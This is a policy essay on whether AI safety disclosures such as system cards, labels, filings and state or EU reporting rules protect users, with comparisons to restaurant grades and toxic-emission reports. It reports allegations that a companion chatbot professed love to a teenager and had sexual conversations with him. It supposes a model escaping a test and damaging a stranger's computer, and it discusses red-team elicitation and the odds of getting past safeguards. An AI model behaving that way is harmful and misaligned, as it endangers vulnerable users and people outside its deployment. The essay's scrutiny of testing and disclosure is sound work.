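OpenAI's system cards grew from one page for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 60 for GPT-5 in 2025, according to Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. However, its card for GPT-5.1 has only five pages. For Anthropic's cards, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives 122 pages for the Claude 4 models, and Khuu and colleagues give more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to an archive note, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Assuming 300 words a page, someone reading 240 words a minute would need more than six and a half hours to finish it.

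Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people open system cards, how much they read or how difficult the prose is. The developers presumably know how many people visit the pages.

The closest substitute is probably the same companies' privacy policies, which are written for the same customers. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of these policies. They averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than ordinary software policies in 2019. The median policy in 2025 scored 15.7 on a standard formula that converts word and sentence length into a US school grade, which corresponds to the last years of a university degree. About three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one vague word such as "might" or "sometimes".

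Shortening a disclosure doesn't necessarily make it easier to read. The Australian statements have a median length of 498 words, about a ninth of the median for a sample of privacy policies from popular phone apps, but Pan and colleagues found the two equally hard to read, at grade 14.2 and grade 14.1. None of the 101 statements passed their test for simple words, even though the official standard requires plain language. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the AI model that marked the statements flagged words such as "prepare" and "engage", which most adults know. Only 6% of other government documents passed the same test.

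A reader can also understand every word and still get the wrong idea. About three in five of the statements never define AI. Australia's tax office does, but its definition excludes analysis that follows fixed rules. A taxpayer who reads that the office doesn't use AI for some purpose might conclude that no computer assessed her case, when a rule-based program could have. Many agencies also promise that a human makes the final decision, but they rarely explain how that person reviews the computer's suggestion or how often he overrules it, so the reader can't tell whether the review is careful or a formality.

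Specialists struggle with system cards too. Two annotators went through the GPT-5 card to identify its claims, then met with a third expert for about ten hours over three weeks. Khuu and colleagues report that the group had to settle what "deception" meant in the card before deciding which claims fell under it. The group identified 74 claims about the model's abilities and the dangers OpenAI had reduced.

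Of those 74 claims, 29 concerned help with biological and chemical weapons, a risk that users can't escape by switching chatbots. Users might be able to do something about emotional dependency, but on that subject the researchers found mainly a promise of further research. This emphasis makes sense in a document about catastrophic risk, but a user who spent hours reading it would learn little that could change how she uses the product.

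Chatbots may make disclosures easier to read. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced AI features that help people search and understand their sprawling documents. A user could now ask a chatbot whether a model is safe for her purpose and get a short answer. But she would still need a reason to ask, and she would have to trust one of the developer's products to describe the faults of another.

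### Using a label that is already on the screen

One experiment with AI systems removed the first two obstacles by putting the facts next to the choice. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, ten each on whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and then saw a new set of ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

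Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. In some groups 3 of the ten systems were bad, in others 6 or 9, and participants weren't told which kind of market they were in. The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well in tests and failed in use because their training data was poor.
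- With full disclosure, they saw the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together identified the good systems with certainty. Only 30 people were in this group, all of them in the market with nine bad systems.

The market with six bad systems shows how valuable an incomplete label can be. Earlier studies suggested that people are right about 55% of the time on these tasks, so someone working alone would earn an average of 16.5 coins per decision. The average is 27 coins when delegating to a good system and 4.5 when delegating to a bad one.

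1. Without labels, a participant who delegates has to pick at random. She has a 40% chance of a good system and a 60% chance of a bad one, so she can expect 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins. That is 3 fewer than she would earn alone.
2. With labels, she picks a system with a high score. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that it is good as 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = ⅔. A count gives the same answer, because four good systems and two bad ones have high scores.
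3. She can now expect ⅔ × 27 + ⅓ × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, which is 3 more than she would earn alone.

So in this market, the label should steer her away from the low scorers and lead her to always delegate instead of never delegating. The table applies the same reasoning to all three markets. Its last column combines the groups with and without accuracy labels, which delegated at similar rates.

| Bad systems in ten | Systems with a high score | Chance that a high scorer is good | Best policy without labels | Best policy with accuracy labels | Decisions people delegated |
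|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 7 in 8 | Delegate | Delegate | 60% |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 2 in 3 | Decide alone | Delegate | 48% |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 1 in 4 | Decide alone | Decide alone | 33% |

In all three markets, people who saw labels with accuracy scores chose bad systems less often when they delegated. With six bad systems, this earned them about 24 extra coins for every ten decisions, a little less than the value of one more correct answer. The gain was about 36 coins with three bad systems and 8 with nine, though the gain of 8 could easily be chance. The labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, even in the market with six bad systems, where they should have reversed the decision about whether to delegate.

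Participants also learned little from experience. Even with feedback after every decision, they kept overestimating the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimating it when there were many. With nine bad systems, three of the four high-scoring systems were bad, so the best plan was to ignore the AI, but people still handed it about a third of their decisions.

The group with full disclosure could identify the system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, nearly a fifth of the 810 they could have expected from delegating every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for other reasons. Seeing nine bad systems alongside the good one in every round may also have discouraged them from delegating. The group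 had only 30 people in one kind of market, so the figure is too uncertain to show how people in general respond to full disclosure.

An AI label with an honest but incomplete score can help people choose between products. People seem much worse at using the score to decide whether to rely on AI at all, which is often the more important decision for medical or legal questions.

Disclosure was also more likely to work in the experiment than in real life. Participants had to pass a comprehension test on the tutorial before they could start, and they earned money for using the labels well. Above all, the labels showed how accurate a system was, which benefits the person choosing it, rather than how dangerous it was to other people.

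### Having a better option and taking it

A person may fully understand a disclosure and still choose what looks like the worse product. *The Distributional Costs of Effective Consumer Regulation* (Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler, 2026) reports five studies in which 3,502 people chose among gift cards that differed in their fees and in how long people had to wait before spending the money. Their choices affected how much they were paid. Some participants had to click to see the terms, some saw them in full as a block of text, and some saw the key terms displayed prominently.

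Prominent terms greatly reduced mistakes when one card was plainly the best. They also narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants, according to Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler's summary of their findings in *When Disclosure Works Too Well*. But when the cheap card paid out late and the expensive one paid out at once, prominent terms led richer participants to choose the cheap card more often, while poorer participants became more likely than richer ones to choose the expensive card. In follow-up studies, financially stressed people kept choosing immediate access even when the fee took $40 of a $100 card.

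It is hard to say whether the disclosure harmed them, but Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler lean towards thinking that it did. Some of the choices amounted to borrowing at more than 200% a year. After seeing the prominent terms, poorer participants reported more financial stress, and the most stressed did worse on a later mental task. They suggest that a prominent trade-off between time and money reminds people that they are short of money, and that this worry crowds out thoughts about the future.

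But someone whose electricity will be cut off on Friday unless she pays $55 is right to prefer $60 today to $100 next month. Reminding her of the bill would probably upset and distract her too, so the evidence of stress fits a sensible choice about as well as a panicked one. It would help to know what participants spent the money on and whether they later regretted their choice. Part of the gap also comes from richer people moving to the cheaper card, which harms nobody. The safest conclusion is that the same clear notice can help people with savings more than people without, even when both groups understand it.

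Something similar could easily happen with AI. A person who can't afford a doctor may read that a chatbot sometimes gets drug doses wrong, believe it, and ask the chatbot anyway, because even a clear warning doesn't give her another source of advice. Other users can't choose a model because their employer or bank has chosen it for them. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about privacy notices, which people may feel forced to accept because they have no alternative.

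Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of letting the company train models on their data, even though users can opt out and keep using the product. Some of the other 93% may not have minded, but many of those surveyed misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do.

### Restaurant grades, the best case for a simple label

A restaurant hygiene grade avoids nearly all these obstacles because it is a single letter displayed in the window, and diners have their own health at stake. It should therefore be one of the simple labels most likely to work.

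Los Angeles County introduced its grades in a hurry. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so what changed was that customers could now see the result. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after. They found three effects:

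- Inspection scores rose by about 5% because of the cards.
- Revenue began to follow hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its takings, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in hospital admissions mattered most. Health was the purpose of the policy, and Jin and Leslie used the admissions figures to rule out the possibility that scores had risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could ruin a business. They also argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall in admissions, so kitchens must have become cleaner.

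Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to adopt restaurant grading, and Fung, Graham and Weil treated it as the model of a well-designed disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined Jin and Leslie's result with hospital records from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared the county with the rest of California, most of which hadn't had such a severe outbreak.

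Ho and colleagues checked this by applying the original method to Southern California counties that had not introduced grades, and found an equally large apparent benefit. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect of grading on admissions was close to zero.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. They point out that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but concede that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it. It seems simpler to explain the fall by an outbreak that was already fading.

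Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The revenue finding is still good evidence that diners respond to letter grades in restaurant windows. The rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the evidence that inspectors had not simply become more lenient was the hospital result, which did not hold up. Inspections can also be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems with the design of grading systems and how officials carried them out.

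Later work with Yelp, a restaurant review site, supports the view that diners respond to what they see while choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. An alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them improved their hygiene. The city had already published the scores, so the improvement came from showing them where people choose restaurants.

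The case for simple labels is therefore weaker than its supporters used to think, but a label at the point of choice can still change what people buy and perhaps what sellers do. Nobody has shown convincingly that restaurant grades made fewer people in Los Angeles ill. An AI safety label would be harder to assign than a restaurant grade, because inspectors roughly agree on what makes a kitchen dirty, while testers have no comparable agreed scale for the safety of a model.

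### A notice on the screen that did not prevent alleged harm

Some AI products already display a short, plain notice where users are likely to see it. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, displayed the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small text. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the site's characters. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) describes the lawsuit that Setzer's mother filed. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot told him it loved him and engaged in sexual conversations with him, and it mentions that the site was displaying the notice at the time.

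These are allegations, and a single case can't show how often such notices fail. People helped by a notice don't file lawsuits about it. But the case shows a limit of notices that is unrelated to whether users read or understand them. The notice corrects the false belief that the character is a real person or is telling the truth. The alleged harm came from an emotional attachment, and people can become attached to a character they know is fictional.

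Repeating the notice may not help much either. From January 2027, a Washington state law will require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Subramanian, who designs software products, expects people to stop noticing these reminders, as they do with banner advertisements. An hourly reminder would also teach nothing to a child who already knows the character isn't human. The law separately requires companies to have procedures for detecting signs of self-harm and referring users to crisis services, which could help even a child who ignores every notice.

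## Finding out who else uses disclosures, and whether ordinary users benefit

Hardly any ordinary users will read a system card, so its effect on them depends mostly on the experts who do. Those experts are usually looking after their own interests or their employers'. Their reading can leave other people safer, unaffected, or worse off.

### The expert readers

| Reader | What they use | What they can do with it | Whose losses they mainly care about |
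|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Transparency reports, security measures, results on the tasks they need | Choose another supplier or bargain over the contract | Their own, and often their customers' |
| Insurers | Incident records, safeguards, estimates of how large a loss could be | Raise the premium, demand precautions or refuse cover | Losses they would have to pay for |
| Investors | Securities filings, legal exposure, who controls the company | Buy, sell, vote or question managers | Their own |
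| Researchers | Test methods and detailed results | Repeat a test and find mistakes | Often the public's |
| Journalists and watchdogs | Published promises, release dates, missing documents | Publicise a broken promise or complain to officials | The public's |
| Rival developers | Competitors' tests, safeguards and promises | Copy them, or do less if others do less | Their own |
| Officials | Published documents and confidential reports | Investigate, sue or write new rules | The public's |

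Clearwater's *Unlocking AI Transparency* advises business customers to use California's disclosures to compare suppliers, negotiate contracts and manage their own risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that buyers and investors could come to expect such reports, which would put some pressure on smaller developers too. These are predictions, and there seems to be no documented case of a company changing supplier over a safety framework. The nearest example concerns customers' own data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable when explaining why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

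Clearwater also expects customers to learn about incidents from developers. But California's law requires developers to report incidents to the state, so a bank that wants prompt notice should require it in its contract.

An insurer can make clients safer by charging lower premiums to those who take precautions, but only if it is willing to insure them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

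Investors were waiting for the same filing for other reasons. Before it appeared, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders kept control.

Researchers need more detail than most other readers. In its 2025 comments on the draft of California's expert report, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a summary such as "low" or "medium" risk is of limited value because outsiders can't tell whether the test behind it was any good. To show why checking matters, it cited the research group Epoch AI, which tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of hard mathematics problems and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own.

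Journalists can sometimes do useful work without understanding the tests, by noticing that a document is missing. CDT points to a March 2025 article in which Shakeel Hashim reported that Google had broken its promise to publish a report with each significant new model. Watchdogs can also compare a developer's promises with its actions, as one did in its complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

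Developers may improve because they don't want to look worse than their rivals. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 points of openness, and CDT notes that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The rise is consistent with this explanation, though two averages can't show what caused it. CDT also reports that some companies later cut back on transparency under competitive pressure. A developer that sees a rival skip a safety report without losing customers learns that it can do the same.

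Officials have used disclosures mainly to write more rules. California's legislators noted that developers' voluntary reports were uneven when they made reporting mandatory. The state has also sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, though an event like that can become public without a system card.

### How informed buyers can protect the rest

Business customers have the most direct influence on a developer of all these readers, because they pay it. They could therefore be the informed minority whose choices protect buyers who don't read disclosures. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argue in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* that lawmakers should ask whether enough buyers compare offers to make sellers compete, rather than whether the typical buyer is well informed.

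In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, a shop has 100 customers, and half of them can tell a good widget from a bad one. The shop stocks 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones, hoping that the experts will take the good ones and leave the bad ones for the other customers. But the other 50 pick blindly, so about 25 of them choose a good widget, and total demand for good widgets is 75. If the shop stocks 75 good widgets, blind pickers choose good ones more often, and demand rises to about 87. The shop can't reserve its good widgets for the experts, and Schwartz and Wilde expect each shop to end up selling only good widgets or only bad ones, at different prices.

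When Congress debated a law on disclosing the cost of loans, one senator said that 10% of buyers could police the market, while a national commission put the figure at between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde point out that neither justified their figure. The share needed changes once a developer can separate informed buyers from the rest, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer has a million customers, each worth $100 a year. Ten per cent of them would leave if the product lacked a safeguard, and the rest would never notice. Running the safeguard for everyone costs $6 million a year, or $6 per customer.

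1. If the developer leaves the safeguard out, it loses 100,000 customers and $10 million, and keeps $90 million.
2. If it adds the safeguard for everyone, it keeps all its customers and pays $6 million, which leaves $94 million. It therefore adds the safeguard, and 900,000 people who never asked about it are safer.
3. Now suppose the developer launches a business version and all the informed buyers move to it. Running the safeguard for those 100,000 costs only $600,000. Nobody leaves the consumer version when the developer removes the safeguard from it, so the developer keeps $99.4 million and the other 900,000 people lose their protection.

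The developer breaks even on providing a safeguard to everyone if 6% of its revenue depends on that safeguard. The few software shoppers who opened a licence accounted for far less than that. But the threshold depends on revenue rather than the number of readers, and a few hundred large companies could easily meet it. This makes the argument more promising for AI than for software sold to individuals, as long as everyone gets the same product.

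The third step also depends on whether the developer pays for a safeguard once or for every conversation. If the $6 million had paid for research that made the underlying model safer, the developer would save nothing by leaving the improvement out of the consumer version, and might have to pay extra to maintain a second model. So safeguards built into a shared model are more likely to reach ordinary users than those that add a cost to every conversation, such as human review.

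Schwartz and Wilde saw that the protection "would vanish" if firms could sort buyers by sophistication. They thought sorting was rarely worth the trouble in mass sales, where a shop has little time to study each customer. They worried more about products such as new cars, where salesmen get to know the buyer, but even there they found little evidence of serious discrimination. An AI developer hardly has to study its customers, because they sort themselves when they choose between a personal subscription and a business contract.

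### Comparing consumer and business versions of AI products

The split between business customers and consumers is clearest in data terms. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI could train its models on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but it did not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic made a similar distinction between consumer and commercial accounts that year. Large companies, which worry about leaking secrets and have lawyers who read the terms, got the safer default. Consumers had to find an opt-out setting, which few seem to use.

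Contracts followed the same pattern. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over the models' output, but their consumer terms capped what a user could recover at $100 or recent subscription fees, whichever was greater.

Safeguards are more mixed, because the same model usually serves both businesses and consumers. Training a model to refuse to help with weapons protects people whichever group is using it. Some safeguards exist mainly for consumers, such as the parental controls OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025. Few businesses would have asked for these, and lawsuits and bad publicity probably explain them better than informed buyers do.

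Business customers may also want fewer safeguards. When Anthropic tightened its protections against weapons misuse in 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate scientific work the blocks would interrupt. That may be sensible, but it means an informed customer can seek an exemption from a safeguard that protects strangers. Schwartz and Wilde's argument holds only if careful buyers want roughly what careless ones want. Companies and consumers both want accurate answers, but a company has little reason to bargain over whether a teenager becomes attached to a chatbot, unless teenagers are its customers.

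Ordinary users are more likely to benefit from disclosures when they use the model through a company that suffers if they are harmed. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a deployer called Klarna, a payments company whose customer assistant uses OpenAI's models. If Klarna reads that a model often gets refunds wrong and adds a check, every shopper who uses the assistant benefits without having to read the disclosure. Raman and colleagues argue that deployers should run their own tests and disclose more about how they use the models, because they are closer to users and know what the model is for. They also warn that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability if nobody can obtain a remedy.

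### What experts did with factories' toxic emissions

Business customers do little to protect people who live near a hazard but buy nothing from the company that creates it. The US Toxics Release Inventory deals with that situation, so it is a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk than restaurant grades are. After a deadly accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to publish their toxic emissions every year. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), the inventory was launched in 1988 to inform neighbours, consumers and environmental activists, whose pressure was meant to make polluters change.

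Reported emissions then fell substantially, and investors seem to have been part of the reason. Companies with bad figures had unusual drops in their share prices, and those with the largest drops later improved their environmental performance.

But factories had to obey other environmental rules at the same time. At petroleum refineries, toxic emissions seem to have fallen largely as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. The inventory may have contributed to the decline, but it wasn't the only cause.

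It is also unclear how much of the decline was real, because factories report their own emissions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. When factories reported large falls, the monitors did not always show matching reductions.

Disclosed figures can also overstate a danger. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. The alarming figures had been on the agency's website, but they had caused no public outcry or enforcement action, and nobody had corrected them. If the figures had been right, the neighbours would have been in danger without knowing it.

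A published number can also improve without anyone becoming much safer. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, studied what American states did to make the inventory easier to use. States that selected and passed on the raw data reduced the pounds of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks. For example, a factory that releases 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant and 10 pounds of a potent carcinogen could nearly halve its total by cutting 500 pounds of the irritant, without changing its neighbours' risk of cancer.

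An AI developer could inflate its count of safety evaluations by adding low-effort tests that its model was bound to pass. Experts are better able than the public to notice this, provided the developer reports each result separately and explains how it was obtained.

### Protecting investors is different from protecting strangers

Securities law is the most developed system of disclosure for expert readers. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose "material" facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. People who don't read the filings still get some protection, because a share has one price. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November 2026 offering for ordinary investors. Someone who got shares in the offering without opening the filing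 paid the same $83 for the same kind of share as a fund whose analysts had studied it.

Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risks included weapons made with the help of AI and harm to humanity as a whole. Investors still bought the shares, which opened at $111.50, about a third above the offering price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

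This may mean that investors thought a catastrophe unlikely, or that they were fairly sure other people would suffer most of the harm. The company described many of the dangers in terms of how they "could adversely affect our business". A shareholder can't lose more than she paid for her shares, so a disaster that does ten times as much damage as the company is worth costs her no more than one that just bankrupts it. The share price therefore can't reflect the difference.

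A longer filing is not necessarily more candid. Mowshowitz went through the document closely for his readers and concluded that it played down the danger quite a lot and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Warnings also help the company that writes them legally, because investors who lose money on a risk it clearly described will find it harder to claim that they were misled.

Expert readers are good at spotting financial gaps. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compared the public filing with the earlier confidential drafts. A table of the company's contractual commitments was blank in all of them, and the blank was easy to see because the table was already there. An amendment on 2 November filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion. The analysts didn't necessarily cause this, because Anthropic would have needed to update its accounts by mid-November anyway.

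Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose using this system for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the disclosure rules, would first explain which AI risks count as material. Companies would then describe how they manage AI in every annual report and announce material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to report important events within four business days. Strauss and colleagues also want to close the exemptions that let very large companies raise money privately and avoid regular reports. Anthropic was still private when they wrote.

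An AI model classified the tone of AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies. Of the filings with enough text to classify, about two-thirds were positive and 18% were negative. Companies rarely mentioned safety and mostly used the form to announce deals and results.

The proposal has advantages because the SEC already has enforcement staff and companies already know the forms. The duty would also cover listed deployers as well as developers, however much computing power a model took to train. But companies would have to disclose an incident only if it was material to their business. If a model escaped from a test and damaged a stranger's computer, its developer might decide that the event wasn't material unless it expected lawsuits or lost customers. Securities disclosure could therefore supplement a safety reporting duty, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

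### What decides who gains

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys economic models in which only some buyers are "savvy". In some models, savvy buyers improve the deal for everybody. In others, savvy and less savvy buyers don't affect each other because they buy different things. In a third group, less savvy buyers pay for extras they don't value, and that money funds bargains for everyone, including savvy buyers who skip the extras. Armstrong found that small changes in the assumptions can move a market from one pattern to another. The table adapts his three patterns to risk.

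| Outcome | When to expect it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gain and others gain with them | Everyone gets the same product, and experts want what others need | A large customer gets the developer to fix a fault in a shared model |
| Experts gain alone | The developer can cheaply give experts a separate version or contract | A company secures a promise of compensation that consumers don't get |
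| Experts shift risk onto others | Passing a loss on costs experts less than preventing it | An insurer reads about a danger and excludes it from its policies, leaving victims unpaid |

One disclosure can lead to more than one of these outcomes. Suppose a company reads that a developer stores conversations and gets the developer to delete the company's conversations immediately. The company's secrets are safer, but if the developer also uses stored conversations to look for misuse, it can no longer check the company's account for someone planning an attack. Training data raises a milder version of the problem, because companies may keep their own data out of training while using a model improved by consumers' conversations.

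When everyone gets the same product, making it easier for experts to compare suppliers also helps people who don't compare. In Armstrong's models, more buyers then become informed, and sellers have to offer everyone better deals. This is a reason to standardise test descriptions and headings even if no consumer ever sees them.

A rule meant to protect the uninformed can discourage the informed from checking. In one of Armstrong's examples, scaled up here to dollars, two sellers offer a product that is worth $100 to every buyer and costs nothing to make. Comparing their prices takes effort that a buyer values at $5. About 95% of buyers compare, and buyers spend around $10 on average, including the effort, though an unlucky few pay far more. If the government caps the price at $25 to help those few, comparing no longer saves enough to justify the effort, so everyone stops comparing and both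 sellers charge $25.

A legal minimum for AI safety could similarly persuade business customers that they no longer need to read system cards. That would weaken scrutiny of faults that customers care about, such as wrong answers or leaked data. It would matter much less for engineered viruses, because few customers were checking for dangers to other people anyway.

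## Choosing what to disclose about tests and risks

Experts can use a disclosure to protect other people only if it has enough detail to distinguish a careful test from a careless one. A developer that writes "we tested the model for biological risk and judged it acceptable" gives experts almost nothing to check.

### What a reader needs to know about each danger

| Item | What a reader can infer from it | What is lost without it |
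|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Which dangers the developer took seriously | An untested danger looks the same as one that turned out to be small |
| Version tested | Whether the result applies to the model on sale | The result may describe a weaker or better-guarded model |
| Effort to draw out the ability | How close the result comes to the most the model can do | A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early |
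| Results, with their uncertainty | How large the danger is, and whether it has really changed | Luck can pass for progress |
| Threshold for action | Whether the result should have changed the developer's plans | The developer can decide what counts as bad after seeing the score |
| Safeguards and tests of them | How much danger remains once the safeguards are on | A well-blocked ability looks the same as an open one |
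| Outside testers and their access | How much a second opinion is worth | A respected name may stand behind a very shallow test |
| Reasons for release | Which assumptions the decision depends on | Nobody notices when an assumption stops being true |
| Later incidents | Whether the tests predicted what happened | Bad tests stay in use |

Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). Someone who reads only "2%" will probably think the model nearly harmless. So a reader needs to know how many attempts the testers allowed, how long they worked, which tools they gave the model, and whether they removed its tendency to refuse.

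Uncertainty matters most when the result is reassuring. If testers attack a safeguard 100 times and never get through, attacks could still have a 3% chance of success, because at that rate all 100 would fail about one time in twenty. A patient attacker would eventually get past such a safeguard. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, explaining that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

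A test result also needs a baseline. SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so a model that only repeats a textbook doesn't add to that risk under the act. A developer shows that a model adds more by giving the same task to people working with it and people working without it, and reporting both groups' scores.

Developers should publish the threshold before they run the test. Suppose a developer publicly commits to adding safeguards if beginners using its model complete at least 40% of the steps in making a toxin, and the test result is 46%. Anyone can see that the developer has to add the safeguards. If it had published only the result, it could argue that 46% isn't very high.

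### What California and the EU require

SB 53 covers most of these items loosely. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and incident response. A developer can satisfy that wording by describing a minimal approach. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

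The EU's *Code of Practice* (unofficial copy by Zacherl, 2025) is much more specific. The table compares the two on each item.

| Item | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Catastrophic risks only | Systemic risks, which the developer identifies by a process it must describe |
| Version tested | A report for each new or "substantially modified" model, with the developer explaining how it applies that phrase | Every version on sale or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ |
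| Effort to draw out the ability | No requirement | How testers drew out the model's abilities, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards on and with the abilities fully drawn out |
| Results | Summaries of the assessments and their results | All relevant results, the scoring method, human scores where they apply, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
| Threshold | A description in the framework of how the developer sets and assesses thresholds | Criteria for acceptable risk, and the safety margin |
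| Safeguards | The general approach in the framework; a summary in the report of other steps taken under it | Every safeguard, why it is robust enough against attack, and its limitations |
| Outside testers | "The extent to which" they took part | Their reports, where confidentiality allows; their access and resources; a justification if there were none |
| Reasons for release | How the developer reviews assessments when deciding, but no reasons for a particular release | A detailed justification, the conditions under which it would fail, and how the developer made the decision |
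| Later incidents | A separate report to the state | An updated report if an incident or near miss seriously undermines the justification |

California came close to adopting a firmer rule on thresholds. According to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, committee amendments would have made developers include their thresholds in each transparency report, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. Under the final text, developers put the thresholds in the framework and the results in the report, so readers have to compare two documents that may use different units.

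The two laws also differ on who counts as an outside tester. The Code requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's act doesn't define outside testers, so a developer could count a consultancy that gets most of its income from that developer.

The most useful item in the Code is probably the requirement that developers state when their justification for a release would no longer hold. Suppose a developer releases a model because the model can't carry out an attack without an expert correcting its mistakes. If the developer writes that down, an official can ask about it when somebody builds a tool that corrects such mistakes automatically. The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable model every six months unless little has changed, which catches more gradual changes.

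The European list is longer partly because the full report goes to the AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher outside government could therefore learn more from a short Californian report than from a detailed European one.

Someone drafting a new duty could add several items from the Code to California's list without creating much work for developers. A developer already knows how long its testers worked, what access outsiders had and why it released the model. Random samples of outputs also take little effort to provide, and they help experts a lot in checking whether the scoring was sensible, although samples about weapons would have to stay confidential.

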